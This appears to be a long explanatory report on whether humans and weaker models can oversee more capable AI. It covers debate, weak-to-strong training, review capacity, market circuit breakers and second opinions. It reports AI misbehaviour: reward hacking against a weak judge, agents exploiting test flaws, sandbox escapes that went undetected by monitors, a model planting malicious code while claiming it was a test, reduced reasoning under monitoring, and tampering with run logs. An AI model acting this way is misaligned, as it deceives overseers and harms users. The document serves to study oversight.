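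These advantages put today's adults in a much better position than a child or an animal. But most of them are greatest while people still understand the system well enough to train and test it competently, as with the sparrows before the egg hatches. They are also hard to extrapolate to superhuman AI, because the stronger party in every real case was human. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, which borrows Cotra's analogy of the heir, points out that as far as anyone knows, nothing vastly more capable than people has ever existed.

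## What do experiments with weaker overseers and stronger AI systems show?

With language models, researchers can vary how much more capable the agent is than its overseer by replacing either with a stronger or weaker model. Nobody can do this with a guardian and a ward. Engels and colleagues compared 14 models, whereas the field studies of human clients compared only two or three levels of knowledge.

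### Four games

Their experiment had four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer judges which answer is right. In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who talk and vote to find the one hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a working program and the overseer has to notice it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the overseer plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

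Each model played the others as both overseer and opponent, so it had two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. Their theory predicts that skill at a game, plotted against general ability, follows a curve with a floor, a rising part and a ceiling, as in the counting game. The slope of the rising part is how many points of skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability.

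| Game | As models become more capable, overseers | As models become more capable, opponents | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | improve | stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | improve | improve more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | hardly improve | improve a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | improve | stay about the same | 9.4% |

These success rates assume the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models if that helps. A judge who tosses a coin in Debate is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher success rate doesn't show that it is much safer. At this gap, the judge does hardly better than chance. The Debate slopes come from only 20 questions. Two other sets of questions gave similar slopes, and on a fourth set neither side improved much.

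Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks in which overseers improve quickly and opponents slowly. Wargames is such a task, yet it has the lowest success rate. If opponents don't improve with general ability, the overseer's chance of success depends only on its own skill, and in Wargames that skill evidently started too low.

Overseers had an advantage in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate assumes that opponents will keep improving faster than overseers, which may be too pessimistic. Stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Overseers were no less likely to notice a working fault when a stronger model had written it. Once a model's faults always work, it can't improve any further in this way. However, the faults in the game were simpler than real ones and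 often obvious to people.

All four estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The weakest model had an Arena rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, so the widest gap in the experiment was 274 points. The ratings might also stop measuring ability at wider gaps, because they come from people's votes. If voters can no longer tell which of two excellent answers is better, a model can improve a great deal without gaining any points.

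### Overseeing in steps

People might be able to oversee a very capable system indirectly, by checking a model slightly more capable than they are, using that model to check a stronger one, and continuing until they reach the system they are worried about. Every step has to succeed, because a bad model that passes one check becomes the overseer for the next.

Suppose that the gap in general ability is *D* points and that the task favours the overseer by *A* points when both sides are equally able. If skill at the task rises point for point with general ability, *n* equal steps all succeed with probability

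[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*).

With a gap of 400 points and a task that favours neither side, a single check succeeds 9.1% of the time. If an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24.0% of the time, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time, so adding the model lowers the chance of success. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, this advantage cancels the gap, and a single check succeeds 50% of the time. Each of two steps then succeeds 76.0% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time. Splitting the gap into three equal steps would lower overall success slightly, to 55.7%.

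| Gap | Even task, one check | Even task, 200-point steps | Task favours overseer by 400, one check | Task favours overseer by 400, 200-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 50% | 57.7% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 19.2% |

Steps therefore help a great deal when the task favours the overseer, but the chance of success still declines. In the last column, every further 400 points multiplies it by 0.577. A larger advantage would help more. With an 800-point advantage, two steps would cover the first 400 points with a 94% chance of success.

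The formula treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors either compound or shrink. The formula also assumes that a model that passes its check will do its best as an overseer.

### How a smooth curve can hide a steep fall

The Elo formula has no threshold, but a gradual loss of rating points can still make oversight much less safe. An overseer with a 1,600-point advantage fails about once in 10,000 checks. Engels and colleagues mention a similar figure from nuclear safety, where the American standard is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Each time the agent gains 400 points, the odds of failure rise tenfold, so the overseer fails about once in 1,000 checks, then once in 100, once in 11 and finally half the time.

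Over the same stretch, the success rate falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, 99%, 91% and 50%. The first 800 points would lower it by only about one percentage point, but failures would become a hundred times more common. Someone who tested the overseer on 50 cases would probably see no failures either before or after that drop.

AI systems' Arena ratings can rise quickly. Google's Gemini Pro, released in December 2023, was rated 1131, and the version of ChatGPT that Engels and colleagues tested in early 2025 was rated 246 points higher. A human overseer's ability does not rise with each release, so an increase like this would widen the gap between overseer and AI by the full amount.

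Even a small chance of failure also adds up over repeated checks. Suppose a company checks a new model every six months, and a single failed check would mean losing control permanently. If each check has a 1% chance of failing, people have an even chance of keeping control for about 34 years. At 9%, that falls to less than four years. Both figures assume that the gap between the overseer and the AI stays the same.

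### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

In the games, the opponent was trying to win. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier OpenAI paper, studied a more cooperative case, in which a strong model learns from a weak one. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also separately trained the same large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done.

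Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student trained on the teacher's answers gets 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers gets 90%, then the teacher's training has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. The student still makes two and a half times as many mistakes as it would if trained on correct answers.

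The students nearly always did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues think this is because the large model already learned most of what it needs in its original training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. On ordinary language tasks, a GPT-4-level model typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training rule that favored the student's own confident answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between student and teacher was widest.

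The method did worst on the task closest to real oversight, reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models.

Burns and colleagues also tried training in steps, with two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. This clearly helped in chess, where a single large step had worked badly. In early trials it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences. Whether steps help seems to depend on the task, as it did in the calculation for the games.

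More supervision can also make the student worse. A student with unlimited weak labels would eventually learn to copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the training examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites 2025 research by Busbridge and colleagues in which even a far more capable student eventually lost its advantage as more labels were added. Correct answers make it easy to find the best point to stop training, but an overseer of superhuman work would not have them.

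Burns and colleagues give two reasons why people might supervise superhuman models less well than the small models supervised the large ones. First, the large models had read a great deal of human writing, so they were already familiar with the human-level answers the researchers wanted. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Second, future models will be very familiar with human mistakes, so they may copy them more easily than the large models copied the small models' mistakes.

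*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 follow-up that nearly closed the gap for one pair of small models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

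The 97% is impressive, but the agents had help that no overseer of superhuman work could give them. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time the researchers' system checked the predictions against the correct answers and reported how much of the gap the agents had recovered. The agents sometimes used this feedback to exploit flaws in the test. In mathematics, for example, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without using the weak model's labels.

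### Debates before a weaker judge

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice normally hears only one side, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people oversee AI this way in practice, by deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy can work reasonably well when the adviser has no reason to mislead. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people working without it.

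Debate gives the judge a second model that argues for the opposite answer. In theory, this lets a weak judge supervise much stronger debaters, under certain assumptions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% of the answers right after a debate and 60% without help. Model judges got 76% right after a debate and 48% without help.

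Much of that benefit seems to have come from hiding the texts from the judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with model judges of various strengths. Debate again helped judges who could not see the text, but less than letting them read it did. In mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Debate therefore helps more when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks ability, and a person judging a superhuman system would have less of both than the system does.

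Debate consistently did better than consultancy when the researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, but half of those advisers had to defend a wrong answer. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend, the judge believed wrong advice as readily as right advice. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, though it also rejected a few more right ones.

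More recent models have had some success even when the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and a second, the critic, agree or disagree with it before a weaker model judged the answer. They tested five pairings on programming problems and abstract puzzles. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

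Debate worked even with a wide gap in ability between the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. A judge that could not have written a program may still be able to check whether it fails on an input the critic names. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an overseer needs enough skill to test a specific objection.

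Most of these experiments used models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played either the debaters or a single adviser. Roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

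Before a debate, judges chose the right claim 41.3% of the time (38 of 92), and afterwards 57.6% (53 of 92). With a single adviser, who might be defending either claim, they were right about 50% of the time. The improvement after debate is good evidence that it corrected some false beliefs, but 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes in small groups, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

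Model judges reacted quite differently to the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results with model overseers may therefore be a poor guide to how well people would do. The human judges really did know less than Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers knew which claims were true. Nobody has yet tested debate on questions that no human can answer.

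### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

In most of these debates, the models had not been trained on the judge's decisions. Such training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what a judge will accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

In one study, researchers recruited 35 people to check answers about long texts within three minutes, and ten students to check computer programs within ten minutes. After RLHF, the models' work was hardly more accurate, but people approved it 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate on that version rose from 43% to 59%, so they would have done better by guessing.

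The evidence that training a model on people's approval teaches it to mislead them is now much weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the original study's code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They still accept that such training gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

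*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence of that incentive. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, about one and a half times the earlier share. In a marketplace scenario, the answers also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and true statements chosen to mislead. Counting these features is a less direct measure than Wen and colleagues wanted, because an answer can contain all of them without persuading anyone of something false.

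In the clearest demonstration so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, acted as the judge and decided whether to reward each solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training. At first the solutions improved, but later the share of correct ones fell while the judge's scores kept rising, because the stronger model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the training was still working. The decline began sooner with an even weaker judge.

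The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for a weaker judge.

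This is encouraging because the help came from the stronger model itself, so it could improve as the model did. The gap in ability was small, however, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems and the trained model 75%. In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, and they expect debate training to usually go wrong without a restriction like this. But 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake to a judge that could not have found it alone, and explanations would probably need to get longer as the gap widened.

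## Can inspection keep up with an expert that is fast, numerous and aware of being tested?

In nearly all of these experiments, the overseer looked at every answer. Someone responsible for thousands of AI agents can look at only a few of their actions, and the agents may finish the work before anybody reads it. They may also notice when somebody is checking.

### How much a reviewer can catch

To catch a bad piece of work, a reviewer has to read it and recognise that it is bad. If the reviewer reads a random share *s* of the work and recognises a fraction *d* of the bad work in it, the chance of catching any one bad piece is *s* × *d*. A team that reads a random 90% of a company's code changes and recognises half of the bad ones has a 45% chance of catching any one bad change. If the company produces 45 times as much code and the team reads no more than before, the share it reads falls to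 2% and the chance of catching the change falls to 1%.

The factor of 45 comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, which is also the source for LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The news site Infobae reports that the filing put daily code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times its 2024 level. The rest of the calculation is an illustration that uses made-up figures of 90% and 50% and assumes that people do all the reviewing.

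The amount of work that needs checking has probably grown much less than the amount of code. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI has sped up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Any estimate of how much more work needs checking depends heavily on which factor is used.

| Growth in work to check | Share reviewed | Chance of catching one bad act |
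|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 45% |
| 1.9 times | 47% | 24% |
| 3 times | 30% | 15% |
| 45 times | 2% | 1% |

A 1% chance of catching each bad act can still be useful against an agent that habitually cuts corners, because the agent has an even chance of being caught at least once after 69 bad acts. Random checks also remain good at measuring average quality. If about 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who can recognise the faults can estimate that figure to within about a percentage point by reading 1,000 randomly chosen changes, whether the total is 50,000 or 50 million. But the chance that those 1,000 include one particular disastrous change is 2% if the total is 50,000 and 0.002% if it is 50 million.

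In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) models what happens when agents produce more code changes than reviewers can read. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a week and recognise half of the bad ones, and one change in ten is bad. If agents make 100 changes a week, the reviewers catch five bad changes and miss five. If agents make 200, the reviewers still catch five but miss 15. The reviewers' weekly count of faults does not show that three times as many now get through. Protection declines gradually in this model, but Gholinejad assumes that reviewers' skill is fixed. The share caught would fall faster if the changes also became harder to understand.

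### Stopping a process that nobody can watch

A reviewer who reads everything an AI agent does may still read it too late. An agent that takes one action a second takes 28,800 in an eight-hour night. A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 240 hours to check them all.

Stock exchanges have dealt with this problem for years. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two main market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that a fund company had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which were bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, whatever the price. Firms with very fast computers then traded the contracts among themselves, passing along more than 27,000 in 14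 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This made trading heavier, so the program sold even faster.

Nobody could have judged those trades as they happened. But the Chicago exchange where the contracts traded had an automatic rule that paused the market when the next trades would have moved the price too far. The rule stopped trading for five seconds, and the price steadied soon afterwards. Individual shares had no such rule covering every exchange, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from the shares' prices just before.

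In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges have since replaced it with price bands that move with the market. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

The five-second pause worked before anyone understood the crash. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, and economists still dispute parts of it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he did not intend to execute.

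Halts can also do harm. On the morning of 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to work out what some investment funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could stop them.

AI work can be halted in a similar way if a machine can measure a warning sign without understanding the work. One such sign is an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it is supposed to stay in. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip company NVIDIA has released a platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Limits on spending or on deleting files could work similarly. It is much harder to find a measurement that would detect subtly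 bad advice.

Whoever orders a halt needs control over every copy of the agent, and the work has to be safe to interrupt. Stopping an agent that is drafting software loses only time, but stopping one that is halfway through moving a hospital's records or defending a network against an attack might do serious damage. A halt also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can recall a secret that an agent has published.

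The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests in 2026, after agents in one of its hacking tests took action against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and how the institute restricted internet access and added monitoring during test runs. AISI resumed most testing around 1 October. It could pause the tests because it ran them itself and no customer depended on them, but the pause delayed its findings about what new models could do.

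A permanent slowdown would have greater drawbacks. Gholinejad notes that a project can limit its agents to what people can review, but that this "forgoes the capability." If METR's estimate is right, giving up AI entirely would nearly halve the pace of Anthropic's research. Having people read everything the AI produces would slow research somewhat less, but a company that did so alone could still fall behind its rivals. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because regulators impose the same halts on all of them.

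False alarms add to the work of inspection. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in a thousand, it would stop the agent working through the night about 29 times. With a thousand such agents, people would have almost 29,000 stopped actions to review by morning and would probably approve most of them without looking closely.

### Behaving well for the inspector

American hospitals seem to give slightly better care when inspectors are in the building. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced visits by the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals. They compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. At major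 teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%.

The patients were similar in both periods, and doctors performed similar procedures on them. After adjusting for the remaining differences, Barnett and colleagues estimated the overall effect at 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. They could not establish what the staff had done differently. An effect this size matters to patients but would hardly mislead an inspector, because the hospital was running almost as usual. Staff who learn of an inspection only when the inspectors arrive don't have time to change their habits or bring in different colleagues.

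Software can behave completely differently when it is being tested. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. They would have passed the laboratory test however often regulators repeated it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

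Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program on purpose, but an AI system could learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives many of the rates. Recent models often think about tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

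Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports on Anthropic's own results from November 2026, in which Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. According to the news site Help Net Security, it used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

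Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

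A low rate of misbehaviour in tests can be misleading if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of tests, and only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects 43% of the tests, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it suspects 90%, it misbehaves in 30% of the rest, and at 96% the figure is 75%. So when suspicion is already common, a few more percentage points can make the same 3% result much less informative. These figures are worst cases, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it, and may behave the same either way.

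How often the model suspects a test during ordinary work also matters. If Mythos 5.2 suspects one as often with real customers as in tests, its suspicion does not help it tell the two apart, and its good behaviour in tests should mostly carry over. A model that always thinks an inspector might be present could even be safer, as long as it responds as hospital staff do.

Some models may behave worse than usual when they believe they are being tested. In July 2026, during the AISI test that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and found that the model often decided its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked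 directly, that attacking would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a test may partly have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or knew they were being tested. They cannot settle the question even though they have far better access to these models than any inspector has to a surgeon's mind.

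### What AI reviewers and complete records add

The fall from 45% to 1% assumes that only people review the work. AI reviewers could increase in number with the agents they watch, and AISI says it is typical to use one leading AI agent to monitor another. If an AI reviewer recognised half of the bad acts it read, it would catch 50% of them at any volume, as long as the company paid for enough computing to review everything.

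People usually still have to decide what to do when a monitor flags something. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers use models to monitor training, but that humans review only part of what those models flag. If a monitor flags 80% of bad acts, and people read half of the flags and recognise half of the bad acts in them, they catch 20% of all bad acts. If they read only a tenth of the flags, they catch 4%.

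The quality of AI monitors is a more serious worry than their number. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name, so it has not risen with every new model. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, even though the researchers tested a version with its safeguards switched off, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

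These figures measure what a model can do when asked to escape, and are weak evidence of how often it would try on its own. Still, the undetected share at least tripled between earlier models and Mythos 5.2. In the review calculation, reading everything keeps *s* at 100%, but *d* can fall quickly from one model to the next. AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the agents they review.

An AI agent's logs can include every command it gives and the reasoning it writes before acting, known as its chain of thought. This reasoning has been unusually useful to overseers because it often reveals what a model is trying to do. However, models increasingly work without writing it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.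 OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Developers largely agree that models are becoming harder to monitor. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although it still finds the written reasoning legible and informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour would be hard to hide or would require long reasoning. A complete record of actions also remains valuable after an incident, if the agent cannot alter it. OpenAI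 has reported that some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but their reasoning revealed the attempts.

Developers can also repeat tests easily. The Joint Commission visits a hospital about once every three years, whereas a developer can run the same scenario 3,000 times in a day. If nothing goes wrong in any run, the true failure rate in that scenario is very probably below 0.1%. But if the model recognises the scenario as a test, the extra runs add little, just as repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test would have added little. Developers would learn more by varying the scenarios, or by checking a random sample of real work, which is closer to what the researchers in West Virginia did. But they can't learn from real work how a model would act in a rare emergency, and customers may object to strangers reading their work.

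### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Automation could widen or narrow the gap that Chan and colleagues describe between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, researchers have more time to check the results, but they could equally spend that time making the next model more capable. A company may also decide it needs fewer researchers. Those who remain would have less hands-on experience of the systems they are supposed to check, and might stop understanding them, as bank supervisors did before 2008.

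The need for oversight could grow at the same time, even if AI makes fewer mistakes per task than people do. If research moves faster, a single decision to train the next model could bring a larger jump in capability than it does today, so a review that is thorough enough now may be too brief then.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to measure oversight, of which tracing defects back to the reviews that missed them takes the most effort. It is easier to record how researchers divide their time, which important decisions they leave to AI, and what each AI system has permission to do. An outsider could check these records without being able to read the code. If a company's output had grown 45-fold while its staff spent no more hours on review, a regulator would have good reason to ask what was now doing the checking, and how often people tested whether it worked.

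## What is a second opinion worth when the experts are copies of each other?

Someone who cannot judge an expert's advice can ask another expert. Since 2016 German patients have had the right to a free second opinion before certain operations, and some Swiss health insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who promise to get one, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. A second opinion from an AI costs almost nothing and takes seconds. But the second expert may be a copy of the first, or a rival model trained on much the same material.

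### Why experts fear a second opinion

The chance to get a second opinion can protect clients who never ask for one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer let clients leave after the diagnosis in one version of their model, which has liability but not verifiability. An expert can still bill a cheap repair as an expensive one. The expert profits from this lie if the client agrees to the repair, but earns nothing if the client leaves.

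Suppose half of all faulty cars have a minor fault, which costs a garage £200 to fix, and half have a major one, which costs £600. Garages charge £400 for the minor repair and £600 for the major one. A garage makes £200 on a minor fault if it is honest, and £400 if it says the fault is major and the driver accepts the diagnosis, so lying pays only if more than half of drivers accept. A second diagnosis costs the driver £30, so drivers get one only if garages lie often enough to make it worthwhile.

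The two sides balance if garages lie about a quarter of minor faults. One in five drivers who are told they have a major fault then has a minor one. A second garage will admit this 75% of the time, saving the driver £200, so a second visit is worth £30 on average. Two worse outcomes are also possible at the same prices, in which garages lie about 60% of minor faults or about all of them. If they lie about all of them, a second opinion is useless, so nobody gets one and garages can keep lying safely.

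Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this pattern no longer holds if garages can set any prices they like. A garage can then specialise in minor repairs by charging so much for the major one that nobody would accept it there. It gains nothing by exaggerating a fault, so drivers can trust its diagnosis. This "specialisation" equilibrium, which builds on work by Asher Wolinsky, is wasteful because drivers with major faults need a second diagnosis elsewhere.

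Neither arrangement works if the experts collude. A specialist who shares in the profits of the garage next door has a reason to send everybody there. The threat of a second opinion also weakens if garages tend to lie to the same drivers, even if they haven't agreed to. In the example, *r* is the correlation between two garages' lies about a minor fault, where 0 means the lies are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. At *r* = 0.12, garages can lie about 37% of minor faults before a second visit is worth £30. Above about 0.13, a second visit is never worth £30, so drivers stop getting second opinions and every garage lies.

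Cheaper second opinions would help a great deal. If one cost £1, as it might from a chatbot, the threat could still work until *r* reached about 0.97, though not if the second expert were an exact copy that always told the same lie.

### Evidence from people

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two laboratory experiments in which second opinions helped. In one, by Agarwal and colleagues, clients who could get a second opinion traded more often and got the correct treatment more often. In the other, by Mimra and colleagues, second opinions reduced overtreatment but made the market more efficient only when they were cheap.

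Evidence from real markets is weaker. When the Swiss dental patient hinted that he was consulting other dentists, the share of dentists recommending fillings fell only from 29% to 27%. Indian insurance agents gave better advice to customers who said another agent had recommended something unsuitable, but they may simply have avoided repeating a suggestion the customer had already turned down.

Second opinions can backfire in theory. In a model by Alger and Salanié, experts recommend expensive treatment to everyone, because clients who knew they had a minor problem could look for a better price elsewhere. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer consider the overall effect of second opinions on fraud ambiguous.

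Second opinions may also make experts take more care. In a 2003 model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, there are so many possible treatments that a guess is never right, and two experts' recommendations match only if both did a proper diagnosis. A client can therefore keep consulting experts until two recommendations match. This would not work with two copies of one AI system, whose recommendations might match because both copies made the same careless guess.

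### How many opinions a panel is worth

Averaging several opinions improves accuracy because mistakes in different directions cancel out. Shared mistakes do not. If *n* equally good experts make errors and *r* is now the correlation between any two experts' errors, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. As the panel grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

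| Number of opinions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
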